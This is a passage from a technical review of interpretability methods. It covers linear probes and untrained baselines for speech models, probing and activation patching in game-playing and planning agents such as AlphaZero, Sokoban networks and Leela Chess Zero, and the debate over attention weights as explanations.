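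Probe accuracy varied across layers partly because the convolutional layers skipped frames. Each one skipped every other position, so the probe had 988,012 training frames at the input, 493,983 after one convolution and 233,916 after two, and each remaining frame covered a longer stretch of sound. A standard text transformer doesn't have this difference between layers because it keeps one vector per token at every layer. When Belinkov and Glass reran the trained network without skipping, the large drop in accuracy at the second convolution remained, but the later layers lost less accuracy.

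Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, studied a network that learns to match images with spoken captions without transcripts. They aligned 5,000 synthetic utterances with their phonemes, averaged the activations over each phoneme and trained a linear probe on two thirds of the data. Phonemes were easiest to recover from the two lowest recurrent layers. The probe did much better on those layers than on the network's input, MFCCs, which are a compact description of the sound spectrum. Even on the MFCCs, it did better than always guessing the most common phoneme, which was wrong 89% of the time.

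Comparing a probe's accuracy on a layer with its accuracy on the input shows whether the network has made phonemes easier to decode, but not whether training was responsible. Even a recurrent layer with random weights could make them easier to decode, because it mixes each frame with the ones before it, and Belinkov and Glass had just found that neighbouring frames help a probe a great deal.

### Trained and untrained networks

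In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) reviewed the earlier phoneme studies, including both from 2017, and found that none reported results for an untrained version of the network. Two of the three researchers had worked on one of those studies.

They compared three networks, each with a copy whose weights were still random:

- a transformer that transcribes speech, with 12 encoder layers
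- a recurrent network that matches images with spoken captions
- a recurrent network of nearly the same design that transcribes those captions instead

On every layer they trained two kinds of probe. The single-frame probe names the phoneme at one frame. The whole-utterance probe receives a pooled vector and predicts, for each phoneme, whether it occurs anywhere in the utterance. These tasks differ in difficulty, so accuracies would be hard to compare. Chrupała and colleagues instead measured how many of the errors made by always guessing the most common answer the probe avoids:

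relative error reduction = (majority error − probe error) / majority error

Suppose the majority guess is wrong on 90% of frames and a probe on the trained network is wrong on 45%. The reduction is (90 − 45) / 90 = 0.5. If the same probe on the untrained copy is wrong on 54% of frames, its reduction is (90 − 54) / 90 = 0.4. A published score of 0.5 would look like good evidence that the network had learned phonemes, yet four fifths of it was available without any training. (These numbers are invented, because Chrupała and colleagues plot their scores without listing them.)

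In the image-matching network, the single-frame probe scored nearly the same on trained and random weights at every layer. With the whole-utterance probe, scores were higher for the trained network than for the random one from the first recurrent layer onward. The recurrent transcriber showed broadly the same pattern. In the transformer, training had a clear effect on the scores of both probes.

The architectures explain much of the difference. A recurrent layer with random weights still combines the current frame with its recent past, which gives a linear probe more information to use, so scores on the untrained recurrent networks rose with depth. A transformer with random weights mixes every frame with all the others from the first layer. Its output is close to noise, and probe scores stayed flat across layers. An untrained baseline from one architecture therefore can't be used for another.

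Chrupała and colleagues recommend always testing an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, and using whole-utterance probes alongside single-frame ones because the whole-utterance results change more with training. The baseline is well justified. The case for whole-utterance probes is weaker, because averaging the untrained network's recurrent activations over time left vectors close to zero, with little information for a probe to use. Part of the wider gap between the trained and untrained networks therefore comes from this averaging, not from anything the trained network learned. Chrupała and colleagues also treat a clear gap as a sign of a good method, which assumes that training taught the network phonemes.

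They also used representational similarity analysis, which trains no probe. It tests whether pairs of utterances with similar phoneme sequences also have similar activations. The results agreed with those of the probes on whole utterances, but on single frames the correlations were weak for both trained and untrained networks.

When tested, the assumption that a probe's score reflects learning held for the transformer but failed for the image-matching network with a single-frame probe. The implications for the 2017 results are less certain because Alishahi and colleagues averaged over each phoneme, a scope somewhere between the two tested in 2020.

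### Layer by layer through wav2vec 2.0

By 2021 researchers usually studied wav2vec 2.0, a transformer trained by hiding parts of a recording and having it pick out the right content from among distractors. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) avoided trained classifiers because the results depend on their design. They averaged all of a word's frames but only the middle third of a phone's, because neighboring sounds affect a phone's edges.

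One measure, canonical correlation analysis, takes pairs of vectors x and y, such as a layer's activation for a word and a text-based vector for the same word. It finds the directions v and w for which v·x and w·y correlate most strongly, then further directions uncorrelated with those already found, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. Another measure sorts the vectors for phones (individual speech sounds) into 500 clusters and calculates how much a vector's cluster reveals about its phone.

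In the version with 24 layers and the most training data, information about phones peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Information about word identity was strongest in layers 12 to 18, and information about word meaning in layers 14 to 16. Activations grew less like the input up to the middle of the network and then more like it, which fits training the model to identify hidden sound.

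A probe's accuracy can fall across layers even if the network has kept the information. Attention can move information about a phone to frames outside it, and a probe that averages only the phone's own frames will miss it. Probes of text models have the same problem, but in speech a forced aligner estimates the phone's boundaries, so it is even less clear which frames to probe.

Because the last layers looked poorly suited to transcription, Pasad and colleagues predicted that a 12-layer model would transcribe better if they reset up to three of those layers to random weights before training it on the task. With ten minutes of labelled speech, the reset cut the share of words the model got wrong from 49.0% to 44.1%, and with ten hours, from 11.3% to 10.9%. This supports their reading of the last layers, but the peaks for phones and words have no such support. The study compared trained networks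 with one another and with standard features, but not with an untrained network, so it did not test the assumption that the scores behind those peaks reflect learning.

### Sound or meaning

A problem peculiar to speech is that a probe for meaning may exploit sound, since words that sound alike produce similar activations for reasons unrelated to meaning. Pasad and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing wav2vec 2.0 with baselines that use only spelling or sound. The model was better than these baselines at predicting which words people judge similar, but worse than models trained to capture meaning.

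In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared the influence of sound and meaning on the same scale. They collected synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy", and near-homophones, such as "dog" and "dig". Two words counted as near-homophones if the number of changed, added or dropped sounds, divided by the number of sounds in the longer word, was at most 0.4. "Mind" and "mound" differ in one sound out of four, which gives 0.25.

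The score for each pair was the cosine similarity of the two word vectors minus the average for random pairs. The subtraction matters because these vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words can have a cosine similarity close to 1. In every layer of all six networks, near-homophones were more similar than synonyms, though synonyms were still more similar than random pairs. Restricting the test to one speaker at a time gave nearly identical results.

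Choi and colleagues cut each word out of the recording before giving it to the network, because all word pairs became about equally similar when the network processed the whole sentence. This removes the context that listeners use to tell a word's senses apart, so the test may understate how much meaning the network encodes. Averaging a word's frames preserved more of the similarity between synonyms, while taking only the middle frame preserved more information about which word was spoken.

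Choi and colleagues then looked at Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,000 recordings on which researchers had treated success as evidence of understanding. A classifier must choose the speaker's intent from 31 options, and one trained on frozen speech activations can exceed 99% accuracy. They built a baseline that only counts how often each word appears in the transcript, with no information about what the words mean, and it scored 100% on the standard split.

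The baseline is given the words, while a speech network must recover them from sound, so a network that fails to beat the baseline may still represent meaning. But a task that word counts solve perfectly can't show that it does. The similarity scores don't rule out meaning either, because a probe could find it in directions that contribute little to the overall similarity between vectors.

### Newer baselines

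Studies from 2026 often follow a network through training instead of examining only the trained network. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT networks on 831 hours of Dutch and tested them for nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. Their main control was a wav2vec 2.0 network that others had trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound. This is a more specific comparison than an untrained network because it distinguishes the effects of learning from speech from those of learning about sound in general.

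To separate categories such as phones and parts of speech, the researchers fitted a linear projection, then measured how tightly new examples clustered. The speech-trained wav2vec 2.0 network scored higher than the control on most measures after about 10,000 training steps, but parts of speech took about 25,000 steps and sentence structure about 50,000. By 100,000 steps the speech-trained networks generally scored higher on everything, so the assumption that the scores reflect learning held. The comparison is less exact for HuBERT, because its training task is also different.

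All the test recordings came from one speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the scores. The part-of-speech training and test data had no words in common, so a probe could not score well by memorising words, which is what random-label controls guard against. The syntax test compared the recovered links between words with both the grammar and a simple chain of neighbouring words. The links eventually matched the grammar better in the speech-trained networks, but they matched the chain better in the control.

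In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues trained a HuBERT and a wav2vec 2.0 network on 960 hours of English and probed every layer at intervals from step 100 to step 650,000. A network has learned very little after 100 steps, so the first column below serves as a rough untrained baseline.

| Property (F1, best layer) | After 100 steps | HuBERT at the end | wav2vec 2.0 at the end |
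|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme identity | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Phoneme boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Stressed syllable | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

On this evidence, the assumption held for phoneme identity, which clearly depends on training, but failed for boundaries. Most of the boundary score was there almost from the start, and some of it may come from the scoring rule. A guess counted as correct if it fell within one frame of a true boundary, which leaves three acceptable frames. If English sounds last about 4.5 frames, as in the Dutch words, evenly spaced guesses would be correct up to two thirds of the time (3 / 4.5 = 0.67) without using the recording. This rough estimate is close to what the probe scored after 100 steps.

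Tanibata and colleagues also repeated the phoneme test with a linear probe. The best layer in HuBERT was the same with both probes at each of the three checkpoints compared, so the larger probe's extra capacity did not create the pattern across layers. They acknowledge that they had no control trained on other sounds and that each network comes from a single run. The stress result is the least secure because it is based on only 4.6 minutes of recordings from ten speakers.

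### Readable, prominent and used

Even a probe score that reflects learning is a poor measure of how much of a representation a property takes up. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker from wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%. These figures can't be ranked against each other because the tasks have different numbers of classes and different baselines. So they reversed the probe, using a linear regression to predict the activation from known features, including the phone, the speaker, the acoustics and the word. They then removed one feature, refit the regression and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained.

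Removing speaker information worsened the prediction less than removing phonetic features did, although the speaker was easier to decode. The ranking depends somewhat on how the researcher describes each feature, since a richer description explains more. The method also works on single frames, which avoids pooling and, as Shen and colleagues put it, minimises "the imposition of text-based concepts" on speech models.

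Testing whether a network uses a property that a probe can recover requires an intervention. Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) asked whether shifting a worse-served group's activations towards those of a better-served group would help. Their probes recovered the speaker's recorded sex from wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and OpenAI's Whisper with F1 scores between 0.924 and 0.941. They derived a direction from the probe weights, or from the difference between the two groups' average activations, and added it to the activations at every frame in one layer.

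The intervention changed the probes' classifications far more than the transcripts. In one wav2vec 2.0 experiment on recordings of men, the share that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. The effect had almost disappeared by the last layer, where the share was 40.56% with the intervention and 39.67% without it. The share of words transcribed wrongly went from 36.76% to 36.88%, a change small enough to be chance.

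Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 of their more promising or informative settings. Errors fell by a statistically significant amount in nine of them, but the largest drop was only 0.684 percentage points, on 36 recordings of Spanish speakers. Because they chose these settings after a wide search, some of the gains may be luck. They also did not test random directions of the same length, so a small gain can't be attributed to the speaker's group in particular.

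The result is strong evidence against assuming that a probe's direction can be used to control a model. It is weaker evidence that the recognisers ignore the speaker's sex or accent, because a constant shift at every frame is a crude intervention, and the researchers computed it from averages that included the padding added to bring short recordings to a fixed length. A six-second clip padded to 30 seconds is 80% padding, so the vectors may partly reflect how long each person spoke. Text models also use padding, but here the mistake affects the one vector that represents the whole recording.

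### Origins, critics and controls

The reference lists of these four studies are a poor guide to their controls.

| Study | Cites Alain and Bengio | Critics of probing it cites | Check on whether the score reflects learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Heer Kloots and colleagues | No | Chrupała and colleagues | Network trained on other sounds |
| Tanibata and colleagues | No | Belinkov's 2022 review | Checkpoint after 100 steps |
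| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's review | None in the main experiments |
| Bourrel and colleagues | Yes | Belinkov's review, Kumar and colleagues | None |

The two studies that cite the original work on linear probes did not compare their main results with an untrained network, and the two that don't cite it have better checks. Shen and colleagues discuss Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but they are concerned with correlated features and include a control for those. Neither they nor Bourrel and colleagues tested the assumption that a high probe score reflects learning.

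Controls in speech seem to have spread mainly through colleagues and other speech papers. Two of de Heer Kloots's collaborators belong to Chrupała's department at Tilburg University. Tanibata and colleagues, in Japan, cite neither Chrupała nor Hewitt and Liang, but they build on the Dutch study and note that their own work lacks its non-speech control. A newcomer could easily miss the argument for controls. The reading list for the 2025 Interspeech tutorial *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* gives six references for probing, all speech-model studies from 2022 or later. It lists the 2020 comparison with untrained networks under a different method, representational similarity analysis.

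## Probes and interventions in agents that plan

A probe on a speech model predicts something about the recording, such as which sound the speaker is making. Researchers studying a network that plays a game or controls a robot also want to know what it has computed about future events.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's network so that the agent collects more reward over time. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward arrives only at the end of the game. The policy is the part of the network that chooses actions.

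Whether an action is good often depends on what happens several steps later. A network might work this out before it acts, which is planning, or it might have learned rules of thumb that link certain states to certain actions. A probe for the present state can't distinguish the two, because the state is already in the input. To find a plan, the probe has to predict the agent's later actions or their effects. But these are often predictable from the present state. An agent halfway down a corridor will probably come out at the other end, and a probe could learn to predict that without using anything the network has computed. So before treating a probe's score as evidence of what the network has learned, researchers need to compare it with how well a probe could predict the same things from the state alone.

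### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Earlier attempts to explain such agents mostly used saliency maps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) instead trained probes on the network inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, but the paper studied the network alone.

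It is a convolutional network with 20 blocks. After each block it holds 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 in all. Each block adds its result to the numbers it received, much as a transformer layer does, but then sets any negative totals to zero:

z(l) = max(0, z(l−1) + g(z(l−1)))

The state is therefore not purely additive. That makes little difference to a linear probe, which reads one layer at a time.

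In this study, a concept is any function that assigns a number to a chess position. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for features such as king safety, and wrote 116 more. They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at every block of the network and at many points in its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty kept most of each probe's weights at zero, which limited what the probe could learn by itself.

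Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 training steps, they explained more than 75% of its variance from the tenth block onwards. Probe accuracy therefore reflected learning for this concept, as assumed, but not for a simple count of each player's pieces, which a probe could read from the input and from every layer at any point in training.

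The study had two controls. One trained the probe on the network's input, and the other replaced the concept with a random number for each position. The second is less demanding than Hewitt and Liang's control task, because McGrath and colleagues had removed duplicate positions. Even a very powerful probe would have failed on new positions, since the numbers it had memorised did not apply to them.

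Some concepts concern the future, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes predicted this concept better at each successive stage of the network, and the researchers concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead. But the position and the rules of chess determine whether such a threat exists, so the probe does not show which moves the network itself will choose.

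McGrath and colleagues said that their probes measure correlation. They considered overwriting activations to test whether the network uses a concept, but worried that this would push the network into states that never occur in play. They also noticed a problem with probing the whole board at once. If one channel of the network is active at the square of any queen that the opponent can capture, a probe with few nonzero weights will cover only the squares where this happens often. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, later searched AlphaZero for concepts without human names. They checked that another AI agent could learn each concept, and asked four leading grandmasters to study the concepts through puzzles.

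### A plan on a grid

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so a single bad push may make the level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play it. The network solved more levels when it had extra steps to process the board before its first move. This looked like planning, although DRC is model-free: nobody gave it an explicit model of how actions change the board.

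*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan inside a DRC network. The network's state has three layers, each an 8 × 8 grid with 32 numbers per square, and every layer is updated three times before each move. The updates are convolutions, so each square's new values depend on its neighbours. The network has no tokens, and it has no residual stream because gates in each layer can erase old values as well as add new ones.

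The researchers expected the 32 numbers at a grid position to describe the matching square of the board. They trained probes to predict two properties of each square:

- *Agent Approach Direction*: whether the agent will step onto the square later, and if so from which direction
- *Box Push Direction*: whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and if so in which direction

Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Nobody can label a square until the level is over, so the researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels and derived the labels from what it did. A probe that reads one square has only 160 weights, 32 for each value.

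Probes on the network's state scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Expanding each probe's input from one square to a 3 × 3 block helped the raw-board probes considerably but made little difference to the network probes. The assumption that each grid position in the network's state describes its own square therefore held in this test.

The raw board is a fairly weak baseline, because a probe that sees nine squares can't trace a route across the level. In a better check, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps. The board did not change during that time, so the input alone can't explain why the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour better after each round of updates. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, probe scores also rose and fell with the number of additional levels the agent solved when it had this extra time.

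To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited its state. At a chosen square they added the probe's weight vector w for the value they wanted:

g′ = g + w

In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally takes the short one. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, where three boxes stand next to targets and a fourth can travel by a short or a long route, they used the box vectors in the same way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

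| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors did better than the random ones in every layer, but the random ones worked surprisingly often, and their results varied a great deal. On Agent-Shortcut levels in layer 3, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded on more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short path, repeated at every step, can keep the agent off it. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there. The 200 levels of each type are rotations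 and reflections of 25 designs, so the sample is also less varied than its size suggests.

### The same probes on harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC network at about the same time. The two studies are not fully independent, because this group adapted their probe layout from Bush and colleagues, and one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, worked on both. Their network, however, trained for 2 billion steps instead of 250 million, and it received an image of the board instead of a list of what each square contains.

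Taufeeque and colleagues objected that Bush and colleagues had used toy levels, most of which need no long-term planning. They tested their own probes on the hardest standard set, where a greedy player fails. The objection is fair for the interventions, but it doesn't apply to the prediction scores, which Bush and colleagues measured on 1,000 standard levels, though from the easiest of the three sets.

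On the hard levels, the probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and the probe for the agent's directions reached 72.3%. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

For interventions, the group found that hard levels needed a more precise edit than adding a fixed vector. Their version adds just enough of the probe's vector p to bring the probe's score for the desired direction up to a target α:

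h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

If the score is 4 and the target is 30, the edit raises it by 26. If the score is already above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores for all other directions to zero, then checked whether the next move followed the edit.

Edits to the planned direction worked 49.3% of the time for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. As a rough baseline, similar edits using probes for which box or target would come next changed the agent's behaviour about 5% of the time. Because the box edits tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box, a second measure counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. On this measure, the rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Three attempts would raise the rate anyway. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed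 in 87% of cases.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the plan square by square? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the plan improve with extra steps? | Yes | Yes |
| Success of editing box directions | 56.2–80.6%, handmade levels | 49.3%, or 82.5% for any direction, hard levels |
| Success of editing the agent's directions | 90.1–98.8%, handmade levels | 7.1%, or 20.7% for any direction, hard levels |
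| Does the network search among plans? | Yes, forwards and backwards at once | Probably not, with low confidence |

The success rates are not directly comparable. Bush and colleagues edited several squares and required the agent to finish the level by a particular route, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and looked at one move. The labels for the agent also differ slightly, since one group recorded how the agent enters a square and the other recorded how it leaves.

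A follow-up from the second group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the gap for the agent's directions. It reports that information about the agent's own path affects its behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that the group's tests had included moments when it was pushing one and moments when it was not. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses its path before it reaches any box.

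The follow-up also largely settled the disagreement about search, in favour of Bush and colleagues. In 2024 the second group had failed to find any signal that ranked competing plans. This time they inspected all 96 channels of the network's state and found paths in 59 of them. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer stores per square. For example, one channel is active at squares from which a box will move right. The network's weights extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative value that spreads back along a path and removes it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

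To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more than 37 path channels, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of them to match the number, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the earlier probes had found a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the channels for the agent's movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe, which supports their conclusion. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The channel scores also appear to come from medium levels and the probe scores from hard ones, so the box probe may have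 been nearly as good a guide to what the network uses.

### Look-ahead in a chess transformer

Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, are transformers with one sequence position for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied causal patching to the policy network of one such version, without the engine's usual search.

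The board guarantees that positions in two inputs correspond, because a square such as h4 always has the same place in the sequence.

Good matched pairs took more work to find because the two boards had to differ in a detail that matters to a player who looks ahead but makes little difference to a shallow one. For each board, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece, and discarded illegal positions. They kept variants that cut Leela's probability for the best move to less than 10% while barely lowering it in a much weaker network. From these they chose the variant that changed the weaker network's output least. This procedure adapted the matched-pair assumption to the new field and could work wherever a weaker model is available. However, a legal position with an extra pawn may still be one that would never occur in a real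 game.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves and the weaker network does not. In each puzzle, the player makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The researchers patched in the opposite direction from the Eiffel Tower example, copying activations from the altered board into a run on the original. Overwriting the follow-up move's destination square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

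One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight between them to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land. It was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on a copy with random weights, which supported the assumption that the score reflects what Leela had learned.

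These results come from a selected set of puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the head in layer 12 mattered much more in one group than in the others. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though the probe's accuracy at that distance was low. In puzzles with two good lines of play, altering the squares of one line often led Leela to choose the other, which suggests that the network represents more than one line at a time.

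Leela's residual stream also differs from the standard one. Each layer normalises the whole sum instead of only its own input:

x(l+1) = Norm(x(l) + f(x(l)))

Patching still works on such a network, but the ordinary logit lens does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the lens by setting the output of all later layers to zero while keeping their normalisation steps. The adapted lens ranks chess moves instead of words. To check that these rankings were meaningful, they made the layers play against one another, and the rating rose from 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network. This is a reasonable test, and it supports the adapted form of the lens's assumption that intermediate vectors can be read with the output vocabulary.

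The lens revealed puzzles for which a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them and repeated the tests for look-ahead, with similar though somewhat weaker results. The probe was 79% accurate, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. The last layers tend to favour safer moves, and steering the activations against that tendency recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this, because they had kept only puzzles that Leela gets right. Patching can correctly identify a mechanism that affects the output without showing that the mechanism determines it.

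### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. It is a transformer with tokens and a residual stream, and much of it started out as a language model, so methods from language research might seem safer to use here than on Sokoban agents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tried causal patching on two of these models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7.

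In both, a model that handles images and text passes information to a smaller transformer called the action expert, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. The researchers patched the action expert. Its tokens represent movements instead of words, so they should line up between two runs even if the instructions differ in length. But its output is continuous numbers, so there is no vocabulary for the logit lens to project onto.

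The researchers built matched pairs by keeping the images the same and changing the instruction. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. Both models reacted most to reversed directions and strongly to an empty instruction, but much less to mentions of absent objects. An empty instruction is an unusual input, so that result is less secure than the others.

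Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predicted movement differed from a recorded demonstration of the original task. They still compared it with that demonstration after reversing the instruction, so a model that correctly went right instead of left would have scored worse. As they acknowledge, their result shows that language affects the movement but not that the model interprets it correctly. They also did not let the robot act on the patched predictions, whereas Bush and colleagues followed the Sokoban agent to the end of each level.

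To save computing time, the researchers first estimated the effect of each replacement with attribution patching, which uses the gradient of the error measure M:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M

The shortcut estimates the effects of patching by assuming that the error changes roughly in proportion to the activation. On a selection of layers, the correlation between these estimates and the results of real patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates were positive where real patching gave negative effects. The assumption held for GR00T N1.7 but failed for π0.5, although both models have tokens and a residual stream. Anyone who uses the shortcut on another robot model would need to repeat the comparison.

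## Attention maps in vision transformers

Each position in a vision transformer's sequence stands for one patch of the image, much as each position in the chess transformer stands for one square of the board. Researchers can therefore lay the attention maps over the image, where the bright areas look like the parts that influenced the prediction. When vision researchers began to publish such maps, language researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a prediction.

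### The dispute over text

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Their main models processed text with a recurrent network, then combined the resulting vectors in a single attention layer.

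The first test measured each word's importance by its gradient and by how much deleting the word changed the output. It then compared the rankings from attention, gradients and deletion using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on movie reviews, but only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

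For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained model and nothing else. In one negative review, the model had put a large weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

The correlations were much higher, about 0.65 on movie reviews, with a network that processes each word separately in place of the recurrent one. Recurrent networks and transformers both mix information between positions, so a weight on the vector at "waste" is not simply a weight on that word.

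Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test, because finding a second possible explanation does not prove the first one wrong. An average movie review has 179 tokens, so many combinations of its 179 weights will give the same yes-or-no score. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

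Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the models needed attention. With the same weight on every word, a news classifier had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. They concluded that such tasks can't settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For predicting diabetes from hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

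They also tested whether the learned attention weights would help a different model. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, using fixed attention weights to combine the words. One set of weights came from an adversarial model, which they had trained to make the same predictions as the original with different attention.

| Source of the weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
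|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the adversarial ones matched them only on anaemia. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later applied the same adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different attention weights.

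Learned attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter, even if other weights would give the same prediction. But neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a particular attention map is faithful, meaning that it highlights the parts that affect the output. Both studies also used models with one attention layer, while a vision transformer commonly has 12 or more.

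### Attention rollout

With several layers, a researcher must either pick one layer's map or combine them. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout for combining them in language models. The usual version has three steps:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A.
2. Mix A equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This accounts for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own vector: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.
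3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all layers, with the first layer on the right: R = Â(L) … Â(2)Â(1).

Take a model with two positions, two layers and two heads. In layer 1, one head gives position 1 the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives it 0.3 and 0.7, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose that position 2 has average weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in the same layer, and that position 1 has average weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 2. Mixing with the identity matrix gives:

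- layer 1, position 1: 0.8 and 0.2
- layer 1, position 2: 0.1 and 0.9
- layer 2, position 1: 0.7 and 0.3

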